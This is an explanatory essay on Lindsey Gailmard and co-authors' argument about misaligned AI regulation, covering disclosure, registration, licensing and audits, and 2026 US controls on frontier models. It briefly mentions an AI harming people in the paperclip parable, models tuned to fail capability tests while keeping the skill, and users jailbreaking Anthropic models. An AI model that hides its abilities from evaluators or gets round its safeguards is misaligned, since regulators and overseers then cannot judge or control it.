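# Lindsey Gailmard on the "AI Regulatory Alignment Problem" and Frontier AI Policy

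## Lindsey Gailmard and the 2023 argument about misaligned regulation

Lindsey A. Gailmard is a political scientist and research manager at Stanford Law School's Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab). She studies how politicians manage the bureaucracy. In 2023 she and ten co-authors examined whether the US government could carry out proposed rules for artificial intelligence (AI), and whether those rules would do any good if it did. She later helped write and edit the 2025 California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which deals with the most capable AI models.

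Gailmard earned her doctorate in social science at the California Institute of Technology and then did postdoctoral work with Daniel Ho, the law professor who directs RegLab, according to Stanford RegLab's *Lindsey Gailmard* page. Stanford University's *Lindsey Anne Gailmard* profile lists seven publications, four about AI and three about who really controls government.

One of them concerns the president's power to fire appointees, which most scholars assume gives the president more control. In *The politics of presidential removals*, Gailmard (2025) built a mathematical model in which that power can backfire. Appointees in the model want to look expert, and the president judges their expertise by how involved they are in making policy. An appointee who knows little but shares the president's goals therefore has a reason to push aside civil servants who know more. The president may do better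 to appoint someone who is not an ally, because that encourages reliance on the civil service. In an earlier model, from *Electoral accountability and political competence* (2022), a majority of voters deliberately choose the less able candidate because they expect a skilled politician to use that skill for special interests. This protects them but also blocks some reforms that would have benefited society as a whole.

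In *Congressional Intervention in Agency Adjudication* (2025), Gailmard, Ho and Mark Krass examined more than two million appeals to the Board of Veterans' Appeals from 2003 to 2017 and nearly 80,000 inquiries from members of Congress about them. For veterans who had not documented any of the official grounds for a faster decision, such as terminal illness or financial hardship, an inquiry doubled the chance of moving up the queue compared with similar cases. Other veterans presumably waited longer as a result.

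All of this work is about powers that seem simple as written but work differently once people respond to them. Gailmard and her co-authors had a similar suspicion about AI rules that Congress had not yet written.

### The proposals of 2023

On May 16, 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a Senate subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal held a hearing on AI oversight (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2023). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed licensing and testing requirements for AI models before release (DW, *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*). According to the law firm Pillsbury, Senators Richard Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker liked the idea of a federal AI agency. By September, Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had a framework that combined an oversight body with licensing, registration, audits and public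 disclosure.

In *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2023) warned that hurried rules might "distract, fail, or backfire." Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) and RegLab published the policy brief on November 15, 2023. The full argument, which the group had already presented at a law review symposium that year, appeared in the *George Washington Law Review* in December 2024 as *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024). Neel Guha and Christie Lawrence were the lead authors, and Ho was the corresponding author. The other eight, Gailmard, Kit Rodolfa, Faiz Surani, Rishi Bommasani, Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Colleen Honigsberg and Percy Liang, completed a group drawn from law, computer science and social science. The author notes do not specify who wrote which part, so the argument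 should be credited to all eleven.

They examined four kinds of regulation.

| Regime | What the law would require | Government review or approval? | Before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Developers or users of an AI system give the public information about it | No | No |
| Registration | They give the government information about it, sometimes with a ban on unregistered systems | Limited | Yes |
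| Licensing | They get government approval before developing or deploying it | Yes | Yes |
| Auditing | An auditor verifies that it meets a law, a standard or accepted good practice | Yes | Not necessarily |

The categories overlap more than the table suggests. Registration creates a disclosure regime if the agency publishes what companies register, and an audit works as a license if the agency must review it before a company may release a model. Guha and colleagues therefore advise lawmakers to start from the problem they want to solve and choose a label later.

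### From a value to a rule to behavior

The authors borrowed their title from AI research, where the alignment problem is the worry that an AI system will pursue something other than what people want. They explain it with a well-known parable. An executive who cares about productivity runs short of paperclips and orders an extremely powerful AI system to make as many as possible. The system kills everyone, including the executive, for raw material. It pursued the objective it was given, more paperclips, in a way that destroyed the value behind it, productivity.

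Lawmakers follow the same steps. They start with a value, such as fairness in hiring, and write an objective that a company can meet and an inspector can check. Companies then meet it, often in the cheapest way. The objective may be a poor stand-in for the value, or companies may comply in a way that defeats the value. Guha and colleagues call either failure vertical misalignment. They also call it regulatory mismatch, an idea they trace to a 1982 book by Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice.

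A tax on AI computing to slow climate change would be a mismatch in the objective. There is little reason to single out emissions from training AI, and a general carbon tax fits the problem better.

Companies can also comply with a rule without serving its purpose, and the failure can be hard to notice. Differential privacy, for example, is a technique that adds random noise to results computed from personal data so that nobody can learn much about any one person. A number called epsilon controls the amount of noise. In the simplest version, adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most *e* raised to the power of epsilon. When epsilon is 0.1, the factor is about 1.1, and the results reveal almost nothing about whether a particular person is in the data. When epsilon is 10, the factor is about 22,000, which guarantees almost no privacy.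 A company could truthfully report that it uses differential privacy with either setting, so a law that required the technique without specifying epsilon might protect nobody.

### The 80 percent rule

The authors' best worked case comes from hiring. Federal guidelines on employee selection contain a "four-fifths" or 80 percent rule. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), enforcement agencies compare each race, sex or ethnic group's selection rate with that of the group with the highest rate. If the ratio falls below four-fifths, they generally take it as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the hiring process works to one group's disadvantage. (The Stanford authors describe the comparison as one with the "majority" group, which is often but not always the same thing.)

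Suppose an employer hires 50 of 100 applicants from group A, a rate of 50 percent. Four-fifths of that rate is 40 percent, so group B's rate must be at least 40 percent. If the employer hires 35 of 100 applicants from group B, that group's rate is only 70 percent of group A's, and the employer falls short of the four-fifths threshold.

A hiring algorithm told to keep the ratio above 80 percent could select five more people from group B. It could also meet the target without helping anyone in group B by selecting seven fewer people from group A, because 35 is about 81 percent of 43.

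Guha and colleagues are more concerned about a third method, which they describe as common, in which developers remove information that correlates strongly with group membership. Suppose a welding test is the best guide to who will weld well, and group B scores lower on average because fewer of its members had access to training. Dropping the test brings the two groups' hiring rates closer together, but it also makes the employer worse at finding good welders and deprives skilled welders from group B of their best chance to prove their ability. Guha and colleagues add in the brief that an algorithm that strictly enforces the ratio may impose something close to a quota, which antidiscrimination law disfavors.

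The rule still works reasonably well as a rough screen that prompts someone to look more closely at a hiring process. It causes problems when a company treats it as the definition of fairness, and software makes that easy because software needs a numerical target.

The guidelines are now in doubt, for reasons that partly echo the quota worry. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law against job discrimination, that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of that law. The department said in its summary that they pressured employers to discriminate by race. Its position goes well beyond the Stanford authors' objection to a crude measure of unfair outcomes, because it opposes holding employers liable for unequal outcomes without regard to their likely intent. The opinion leaves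 private lawsuits and state law in place, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). The EEOC has also sent a proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Its agenda projected final action in November 2026, according to another National Law Review article. Companies that built their fairness checks around the 80 percent figure may soon find that its main federal source has withdrawn it.

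### When the values themselves collide

A rule can match its purpose perfectly and still conflict with another purpose. Gailmard and her coauthors call this value conflict, or horizontal misalignment, and their main example is the tradeoff between privacy and detecting bias.

To find out whether a benefits program treats racial groups differently, an agency has to know the race of the people who apply, but the Privacy Act of 1974 requires federal agencies to limit the personal information they keep. When an executive order on racial equity required agencies to look for disparities in their programs, 21 of 25 cited data problems as an obstacle. Guha and colleagues take that count from a 2023 study by Arushi Gupta, Ho and others. The count shows that data problems were widespread, but it doesn't separate those caused by privacy law from those caused by old forms and poor records, which an agency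 could fix without giving up any privacy. Some of the conflict could also ease if a separate office held the demographic data, though somebody would still have to collect it.

The government can lose demographic data for reasons unrelated to privacy. In July 2026 the EEOC voted 2 to 1 to propose ending a requirement, in force since 1966, that larger employers report the sex, race and ethnicity of their workers by job category (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). The commission argued that the reports burden employers, are unnecessary for enforcement and may themselves encourage discrimination. The forms contain headcounts, so they intrude little on anyone's privacy. The dispute is over whether the government should measure these differences at all, which a better technique would not settle.

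Other conflicts on the list bear more directly on advanced AI. Lawmakers want the country to develop AI faster than its rivals, but they also want safeguards that slow development. Restricting access to powerful models might reduce misuse, but outside researchers find it easier to check a model for bias when they can download it. Even a single value, such as fairness, can involve conflicting goals. Computer scientists have proved that when two groups differ in how often some outcome occurs, an imperfect risk score cannot be equally well calibrated for both groups and also balance its errors between them, so someone has to choose which kind of fairness matters more.

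Guha and colleagues want Congress to make such choices openly. If it enacts only broad principles, such as requiring AI to be fair, private, accurate and explainable, then agencies and companies will decide which principle gives way, and companies have an obvious interest in the answer. Guha and colleagues concede that the alternative is risky too. Legislators who start arguing over the details may pass nothing, as happened with general privacy legislation over the previous decade. I think this recommendation is their most durable, because it does not depend on what AI can do in any given year.

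### Two tests of feasibility

A rule that fits its purpose may still be impossible to carry out. Gailmard and her co-authors first ask whether a rule is technically feasible, meaning that engineers have an agreed way of doing what it demands. In 2023 the Blumenthal-Hawley framework called for watermarks, hidden signals that identify AI-generated material, but experts disputed whether anyone could watermark text reliably. A duty to explain every AI decision had worse problems, because the available methods worked poorly on the most advanced systems, specialists disagreed about which method to use, and some methods made the systems less accurate.

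Institutional feasibility concerns the government's staff, skill and authority. Fewer than one percent of new AI PhDs entered public service in 2022. Federal agencies had trouble even listing the AI systems they used themselves. At least eight agencies already regulated some use of AI, from medical devices to self-driving cars, so a new AI agency would have to take over their powers or negotiate with them. Guha and colleagues preferred to strengthen the existing agencies.

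Guha and colleagues deliberately leave out political feasibility, meaning whether Congress would pass a rule and whether regulators could withstand pressure afterward. This is a large omission, and Gailmard studies the subject elsewhere. Guha and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect rule may be the only one legislators can agree on. A rule that looks misaligned next to an ideal one may still be better than none, and their framework offers no way to measure how much misalignment is too much.

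### Bioweapons, and the case against waiting

Their most contested example is biological weapons. The article opens in 2010, when advances in synthetic biology led to a congressional hearing and fears of homemade pathogens that did not come true. The authors saw similar fears in 2023, after an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students without scientific training questioned chatbots for an hour. The organizers concluded that language models would make dangerous biological knowledge much more accessible.

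Guha and colleagues doubted it. They argued that the risk that matters is marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what a person could already do without it. Much of what the chatbots supplied was in public sources, and someone who lost access to one model could turn to another. They thought stricter oversight of laboratories and of companies that make synthetic genes might do more good, since an attacker needs materials and equipment wherever the knowledge comes from. They did not rule out restricting more capable models later.

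Their evidence was thin even for its time. If a model's facts also appear in an encyclopedia, the model has revealed no secret, but it could still help a beginner as a patient tutor would. Uplift studies test for this by comparing people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. In a randomized trial that the research group Active Site ran in mid-2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks relevant to biological risk. About 5 percent of those with AI models completed the core sequence, against about 7 percent of those without, a difference that chance could easily explain. That fits the 2023 argument that practical work is the harder barrier. But so few people finished in either group that the trial could not rule out a modest benefit, and models have improved a good deal since.

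The companies' own safety reports support more caution. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make such a weapon. OpenAI took a similar step with ChatGPT agent that July. Both companies described these as precautions and said they had no definitive proof of the danger. By then policy could no longer safely rely on the comparison with an encyclopedia, though nobody had shown that a model could help a novice through every step of making a weapon.

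Regulators can study the many decisions a biased hiring tool makes and correct the rule that governs it. With a catastrophe, though, the first clear evidence may be the event itself. If a pandemic would cost $10 trillion, a rule that cut its yearly probability by 0.01 percentage points would be worth $1 billion a year. No experiment could detect a change that small, so requiring firm evidence before acting would in practice mean rejecting the rule.

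The authors have a partial answer. The calculation assumes that the rule lowers the probability of the loss. If attackers can simply switch to another model, the calculation fails however large the possible loss is. Laboratory controls also let a government act now without first settling how much AI adds to the risk. But the authors' point about feasibility is also a reason not to delay. They estimated that a licensing system would take months or years to set up, so a government that waits for proof before starting will go without one for that long after it has the proof.

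## Objections to licensing and registration, and how they have fared

The people who called for licensing in 2023 wanted it in place before there was proof of danger. A group led by Markus Anderljung, which included researchers at OpenAI, made the fullest case in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). It covers frontier models, the most capable of the large, adaptable systems known as foundation models. Developers may discover what such a model can do only after releasing it. Its safeguards may fail in use, and once other people copy or steal the model, nobody can recall it.

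The group therefore wanted government to step in before models were released, as it does with drugs. If models posed severe enough risks to public safety, developers would need a "license to widely deploy" them. Guha and colleagues note that the group also considered licenses for development, since someone could steal a model that its developer never meant to release. To get a development license, a company might have to protect the model against theft, assess the risks before training and keep a register of incidents.

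Two Senate proposals differed in what they would license. The oversight body in the Blumenthal-Hawley framework would have licensed "sophisticated general-purpose" models and models used in high-risk situations, provided that their developers tested them before release and reported incidents. Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham's proposal would have licensed companies, and only "dominant" ones with enough monthly users and sales. Guha and colleagues point out that OpenAI was fairly obscure until it released ChatGPT. A rule based on market size would therefore have missed the company whose product set off the debate.

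In a July 2023 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly proposed a milder measure, a national registry of models more advanced than the GPT-4 generation. Developers would tell the government about a model's design, size, training process and training data, and nobody could lawfully use an unregistered model. Such a registry lets officials know that a model exists and who made it, without requiring them to decide whether it is safe.

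Cuéllar also co-wrote the Stanford article, which criticizes registration at length. The two positions are closer than they look, because the article objects mainly to broad or burdensome registries and supports a light one.

### Deciding which models count

A registry needs a rule for who must register. The simplest is a compute threshold, which covers a model once its training has used more than a set number of arithmetic operations. Engineers often estimate the operations used in training as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 2, which has 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens. That comes to about 8.4 × 10²³ operations. President Biden's October 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶, about 120 times higher. President Trump rescinded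 the order in January 2025.

Developers can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, and few can afford to exceed a high threshold. But Guha and colleagues object that compute measures how much computation went into a model, when regulators care about how dangerous it is. If better methods let small models do what only large ones could do before, a fixed threshold will miss more and more of the dangerous models, and regulators will have to keep lowering it.

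Their examples support this only in part. One is Alpaca, a small Stanford model trained on the answers of a much larger OpenAI model. It showed that abilities can spread cheaply after someone else has paid to develop them, but not that a small developer can reach the frontier alone. Another is a model that its maker said had matched GPT-2 XL with 160 times less computation. GPT-2 XL dates from 2019, so the comparison provides little evidence about the most advanced systems of 2023. Like the 80 percent rule in hiring, a compute threshold works as a first screen because it finds the developers who are trying something new, but it is a poor way to find every dangerous model.

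Regulators could instead test models' abilities directly. One draft bill would have covered models that scored at least 1300 on the SAT, the American college entrance exam. But models learn from web text that may include the test questions, so a high score can come from memorization. A company that wants to avoid registration can also adjust its model to fail the test while keeping the underlying skill. For the most serious dangers, researchers in 2023 had no agreed test.

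Even an accurate score may become outdated after a model's release, because people can improve the model by training it further, prompting it differently or connecting it to other software. A regulator may find a model harmless in March and learn in June that a new tool has made it dangerous.

Companies will also design around any limit the government sets. After the United States restricted exports of powerful chips to China, Nvidia made a slower chip that fell just under the limit. Guha and colleagues suggest that an AI developer could similarly build several models below a compute threshold and combine their outputs. Avoidance may still serve a rule's purpose when a company builds something weaker to escape it, so regulators have to distinguish this from avoidance that defeats the rule.

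### Too many forms and too little enforcement

Even if the government solves the problem of definition, it still has to read what companies send it. When the Stanford group wrote, developers had shared more than 120,000 models on the website Hugging Face. If only 1 percent had to register, that site alone would account for 1,200 filings, and officials could confirm many of their claims only through a detailed audit.

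The number is alarming for a registry that covers every model used in a field like health care or policing. It matters much less for a frontier registry like the one Cuéllar proposed, because only a few companies build frontier models.

Enforcement is a more general problem. Federal law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to report their results in a public database. In one sample, almost 55 percent of trials broke the reporting rules. Sponsors could be fined thousands of dollars a day, but officials at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the National Institutes of Health avoided punishing anyone. This is good evidence that a legal duty to register achieves little without enforcement, though it does not show that AI regulators would be equally timid.

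A burdensome registry could even leave the government knowing less, despite the added paperwork, if it drove away academics and volunteers. Much of what people understood about large models in 2023 came from their work with models they could download.

Guha and colleagues nevertheless see uses for a light registry. If three hospitals report similar failures, regulators need to know whether the hospitals were using the same model, which version it was and whom to call. Registration gives each model an identity that links such reports. There is also some evidence that registration improves honesty, as hedge funds misreported less after they had to register. Regulators could also borrow another practice from clinical trials and require developers to record which tests they plan to run before seeing the results, which would make it harder to publish only the favorable ones.

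### Licensing a model with no fixed use

Licensing has all these difficulties and a harder one, because someone has to decide what is good enough to license. Safety officials can crash-test a car because they know roughly how cars crash. But a foundation model may be used for tasks as different as writing software and giving medical advice, and its developer cannot list all its uses in advance. Guha and colleagues ask how anyone could set a standard for such a model.

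The FDA offers the closest real test of AI licensing, because it already licenses AI medical devices. By August 2024 it had approved 950 of them, the first in 1995 but most in the previous five years, including 221 in 2023. So an agency with enough expertise can license AI products in large numbers.

However, it mostly handles products with one stated purpose, which reviewers can test them for. Most of these products also took a lighter route, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. That route would be little help with a frontier model whose risks come from what is new about it.

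Updates are difficult to license even for narrow devices. An AI system can get worse over time or when a hospital uses it on different patients, so its maker may need to adjust it often. Requiring a new license for each adjustment may leave patients with the worse version, but if no adjustment requires one, the license soon stops matching the product. The FDA has been trying a compromise called a predetermined change control plan, in which it approves certain limited future updates along with the device. These plans do not cover use in a new setting or patient population, where a model may need the most adjustment.

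Another objection is that licensing may be too slow for AI. The FDA's median review time for new drugs was 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992. By 2018 it had fallen to about 10 months for standard applications, but researchers found that the agency may have saved time by accepting weaker evidence. Even if reviewing an AI model took only 10 months, its developer would probably have a better one ready before the review ended.

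The Stanford objection about fixed uses has less force against a license that covers only a few specific dangers, such as help with cyberattacks, than against one meant to certify that a model is safe, fair and accurate in general. A government can test for those few dangers and leave the model's other uses to ordinary law. Anderljung's group had roughly this narrower kind of license in mind.

### Who gains from a license

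Licensing can also protect the companies that already have licenses. In one study, the median cost of bringing a new drug to market was $1.141 billion, and the pharmaceutical industry is known for limited competition. Guha and colleagues fear that AI development would likewise be limited to the few large companies that could afford to comply. Fewer outsiders would then be able to examine the most advanced models for faults.

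How much licensing would harm competition depends on where the threshold is set. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars training a model can probably afford to apply for a license, but a university group or a small open-source project cannot. Repeatedly lowering the threshold to catch smaller models would address one of the Stanford group's objections but worsen another, because it would do more and more harm to competition.

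Another objection is capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Microsoft joined Altman in asking for licenses, and its 2023 plan covered both advanced models and the data centers that run them. Guha and colleagues report that the number of organizations lobbying on AI rose from 30 in 2017 to 158 in 2022. Research on medical professions suggests that lobbying by physicians' groups makes a state more likely to license health care jobs.

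None of this proves that the AI companies wanted protection, since they may have believed what they said about the danger. A rule that helps a company can also be a good rule. The evidence on occupational licensing is mixed. A 2015 White House report found that licensing reduced employment in the licensed professions, while other studies found that quality improved when states first licensed some kinds of health care. Lawmakers have reason to be suspicious when companies ask for a license, but they still have to judge each proposal on its merits.

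### Existing agencies or a new one

Guha and colleagues opposed the new federal agency that most licensing plans included, which they call a superregulator. They noted that at least eight agencies already had some authority over AI, and that government reorganizations had a poor record. The political scientist James Q. Wilson compared presidents' enthusiasm for reorganizing to other people's enthusiasm for fad diets, and said the results were similar. Some former officials of the Department of Homeland Security, which Congress assembled from many agencies after the September 11 attacks, say the merger made coordination worse. A new AI agency might also hire experts away from the agencies that most needed them.

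As an alternative, the group suggested an office of AI specialists that other agencies could consult. Their model was the Office of Technology Assessment, which wrote more than 750 reports for Congress over 23 years before closing in 1995. They acknowledged that agencies might ignore the office if consulting it were optional and resent it if consulting it were required.

This argument has a gap. Each of the eight agencies they name regulates AI in a particular use, such as medical devices, lending, housing or cars. None is responsible for examining a general-purpose model before anyone has decided what to use it for. Their own point that foundation models have no fixed task is therefore a reason to doubt that existing agencies can cover them. Strengthening the FDA, for example, would help a lot with medical AI but do almost nothing about a model that can break into computer networks.

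### The government acts without a license law

Congress enacted neither Senate plan, but in 2026 the federal government began to control the release of frontier models anyway. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) calls this a de facto licensing system. Adam Conner works at a liberal think tank that opposes much of what the Trump administration does, but a writer in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) used nearly the same words in June.

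Anthropic's announcement in April that its model Mythos had powerful hacking abilities prompted Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2. The order told agencies to design a voluntary system for examining such models. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), agencies were to create a classified test of hacking ability and use it to decide which systems were "covered frontier models." Developers could then give the government up to 30 days with a new model before sharing it with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order opened with a promise not to burden the industry and disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*).

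Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. The America First Policy Institute, which is sympathetic to the administration, says the department acted after a demonstration that users could "jailbreak" the models, or get around their safeguards. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on use by foreigners, but in practice Anthropic withdrew both models from the public entirely until July 1.

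OpenAI was next, releasing GPT-5.6 on June 26 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had requested the limited release. Altman, who had asked the Senate for licensing three years earlier, called this "bad news." The administration cleared a wider release on July 8, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Lee (2026) wrote in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that the treatment of OpenAI settled that the government had adopted a policy for the whole industry rather than singling out Anthropic.

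All this happened before the voluntary framework existed. The administration reportedly finished it in early August but did not publish it. When Conner wrote in mid-October, outsiders still did not know which models it covered.

### How the objections held up

Deciding which models count has proved difficult. Trump's order left "covered frontier model" undefined and gave officials 60 days to find a definition. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump’s Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Vinh Nguyen called this the order's most consequential provision and the hardest to carry out. Officials chose to test what a model can do instead of relying on a compute threshold, which is consistent with the Stanford group's criticism. A secret test is also harder to train for, but a developer that cannot see it may not know whether the rules apply to its model. *Five Questions the US Government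 Should Answer*, in Tech Policy Press, suggests keeping the detailed tests secret and publishing a simple screen, based on computation or ability, that tells companies when to expect a review. Compute thresholds would then serve only as a first filter, the role they suit best.

Events also support the warning that a model's risk can change after release. The government reacted after somebody found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's models. A one-time license would not have prevented this unless reviewers had found the same weakness first. But officials did not need a standard for every possible use of the model. They focused on the risk of hacking, so the claim that nobody can license a model without a fixed task now looks too strong.

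The Stanford estimate that licensing would take months or years to set up needs the most revision. The government restricted Anthropic's models ten days after the order and cleared GPT-5.6 twelve days after its limited release. It moved that fast by leaving out most of what makes licensing slow, including public standards and a formal way to apply. Heath (2026) argues in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the new system rests on broad executive discretion and tries to bypass ordinary rulemaking. That may not last if courts treat AI models or their outputs as protected speech, because a licensing system would then need clear criteria, prompt decisions and a right of appeal. The Stanford estimate may still be about right for a system with those features.

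Secrecy also makes it impossible to judge whether the controls matched the harm. Outsiders cannot tell what, if anything, Anthropic had to fix before its models came back, or whether the 19 days without them stopped any attacks. The Center for American Progress accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions with mandatory disclosure and court review.

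The result on the choice of agency is mixed. The administration did not create a superregulator, as the Stanford group had advised, but it relied on the Commerce Department, the Treasury, the National Security Agency and several other agencies, none of them among the eight on the group's list. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order provided no new money and left it unclear who would do some of the technical work. The concern about government capacity therefore remains, and spreading the work among security agencies has also raised concern about who can hold them to account.

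The fear of regulatory capture has fared worst, at least in its 2023 form, since the industry did not get to design a comfortable license for itself. Some companies were so unhappy that they missed Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). But a system without public rules invites a different abuse, in which officials approve a friend's model and delay a rival's. Conner raises this possibility but cites no case of it. Tech Policy Press's *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* argues that the approach already strengthens the intelligence agencies and a handful of powerful companies. The cases so far involve two of the largest developers, so it is unknown whether the approach has kept smaller ones out of the market or whether regulators would be overwhelmed by applications.

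The objection that developers would evade the rules has not been properly tested either. Anthropic and OpenAI run their most advanced models on computers they control, so they can switch off access when the government demands it. The order is voluntary, so it would leave gaps if a major developer declined to take part, but after June 12 a company had good reason to think that refusing would harm it. Foreign developers have less reason to fear such harm. The consultancy Stratfor, in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), warned that the restrictions could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals, but this was a forecast made a few weeks into the policy.

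The hardest case is an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters for anyone to download. Withdrawing the model from the developer's website doesn't remove the copies other people already have. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help with such models, but only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

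## Whether disclosure and outside audits can work

Disclosure requires much less of a government than licensing does. An agency has to decide what companies must publish, but it doesn't have to judge whether a system is safe. Lawmakers also find disclosure easier to agree on. A legislature split over banning police face recognition may still agree that the public should know which departments use it. Guha and colleagues accept these advantages, but they doubt that publishing information does much good unless somebody can use and check it.

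They describe three levels of disclosure. At the institutional level, a company or agency lists the ways it uses AI. At the system level, a developer describes one product, including how it trained the product and how well it performs. At the level of a single prediction, a lender might have to tell an applicant why its software scored her as a poor risk.

Explaining each prediction could be very expensive, because a large platform makes millions of them a day. Disclosures about a whole system can require foresight that nobody has. For example, federal guidelines ask developers to outline a project's potential effects, but a developer may not be able to tell in advance which effects are likely or how serious they will be.

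### When disclosure helps

Guha and colleagues draw on research into older disclosure laws, which suggests that disclosure works best when people can understand the information, act on it and verify it. Company accounts come close to meeting all three conditions. Analysts explain them to ordinary investors, who can easily buy something else, and shareholders can sue over false statements. Few other markets have all these features. Californians see so many cancer warnings, and Europeans so many cookie notices, that they often ignore them. Fuel-efficiency figures help a family choose between two minivans but hardly matter to someone choosing between a minivan and a two-seat convertible.

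Federal regulators long ago stopped randomly sampling food products to verify their labels. The Government Accountability Office concluded in 1994 that the accuracy of about 500,000 labels would depend largely on the food industry. Yet people who want "nutrition labels" for AI tend to assume that food labels are reliable.

For AI, the group recommends disclosing how a system performs over disclosing how its developer built it. A doctor deciding whether to trust an AI diagnosis can use the system's error rate, but a list of its training data would help her little. Even experts struggle to predict a model's behavior from such a list. Meta trained its Galactica model on carefully selected scientific writing, but the model still produced false scientific information.

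Disclosure can also make decisions worse. In several studies, advisers who revealed a conflict of interest gave more biased advice, and their clients felt more uncomfortable turning it down.

### The federal inventory

The US government has tried requiring disclosure from its own agencies. A 2020 executive order told them to publish inventories of their uses of AI. Before the order, a team of about thirty Stanford students had needed more than a year to compile a similar list, because the uses were spread across hundreds of agencies and officials disagreed widely about what counted as AI.

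The agencies did no better. At most half of those that demonstrably used AI published an inventory, and small agencies had more trouble than large ones. Customs and Border Protection, which scans travelers' faces, at first refused to classify the scanning as AI. The Department of Homeland Security's public inventory still omitted it in September 2023, but the department had added it by August 2024, after academics pointed out the gap.

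Outsiders caught this omission because a 2020 report had already described the face scanning. They would have struggled much more to notice a program that nobody had written about. The estimate that half of agencies complied has the same limitation, since it covers only agencies that researchers could show were using AI.

Local governments have had similar trouble. Officials in New York City once worried that rules on automated decisions would cover "every calculator and Excel document." The city now publishes an annual list of its algorithmic tools, but it relies on agencies to report their own, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). A city spokesman replied that the list published in March had a record number of entries, but it isn't clear from the list alone whether agencies are reporting more honestly or simply using more AI.

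### Gailmard's 2025 paper on fairness

Gailmard returned to disclosure in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025), written with six co-authors, including Ho and Bommasani. They ask what fairness can require of a model that people may use for almost anything. They argue from existing research and law and ran no experiment of their own.

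Raman and colleagues point out that fairness depends on context and that a general-purpose model has no fixed context. If a developer trains a model never to produce racist language, for example, historians may be unable to use it to find clauses in old property deeds that barred people of certain races from owning a home. Raman and colleagues therefore propose duties to gather information rather than targets for outcomes, such as the 80 percent ratio in hiring.

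They divide these duties between two groups. Providers, such as OpenAI and Meta, make a model available to others, while deployers build it into a product or use it in their own work. A provider should study how its training decisions affect fairness later on, or reveal enough for outsiders to study it. It should also disclose who uses its model. If employers, landlords and schools all rely on the same flawed model, they may repeatedly reject the same person, and nobody will see the pattern without knowing that they share a model.

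Raman and colleagues want deployers, who are closer to the people affected, to disclose which social groups use their product, how it personalizes its answers and what people use it for. They also want companies and outsiders to run several kinds of tests, because each kind misses something.

| When, and on what data | Tests by the company | Tests by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, artificial data | Benchmarks | Rewards for finding faults |
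| Before release, real data | Tests on historical records | Compliance audits |
| After release, artificial data | Simulations | Public attempts to provoke bad behavior |
| After release, real data | Comparing versions on live users | Incident reports |

The paper retains the earlier article's doubts about training data and doesn't ask companies to disclose what they trained a model on, partly because researchers don't yet know how to interpret that information. But it gives disclosure a larger role. The earlier article raised the concern that consumers can't follow technical documents. The new paper would reserve some information, such as demographic data, for auditors and agencies, who are more likely to understand it. This also reduces the conflict between privacy and detecting bias.

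The proposal is weakest on verification. Deployers would report their own uses of AI, a task federal agencies did poorly. Raman and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest starting with high-risk fields or voluntary standards. They cite only a handful of cases in which published findings led a company or police department to change a system, and concede that transparency doesn't guarantee accountability.

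Some developers already publish more than the law requires. OpenAI has compared the answers its chatbot gives users from different backgrounds, and Anthropic has analyzed how people use its models in different parts of the economy. Outsiders couldn't have done the OpenAI study, because it relied on sensitive internal data. But when a company runs its own study, it chooses the question and what to publish, which is the main reason to bring in an auditor.

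### What counts as an independent audit

Audits differ in who conducts them. In a first-party audit, a company's own employees examine its system. In a second-party audit, a customer examines a supplier's product, often before buying it. A third-party audit is supposed to be done by someone independent of the company. In accounting, independence means the auditor takes no money from the company except the audit fee. Public inspectors follow a stricter standard and take no money from the company at all.

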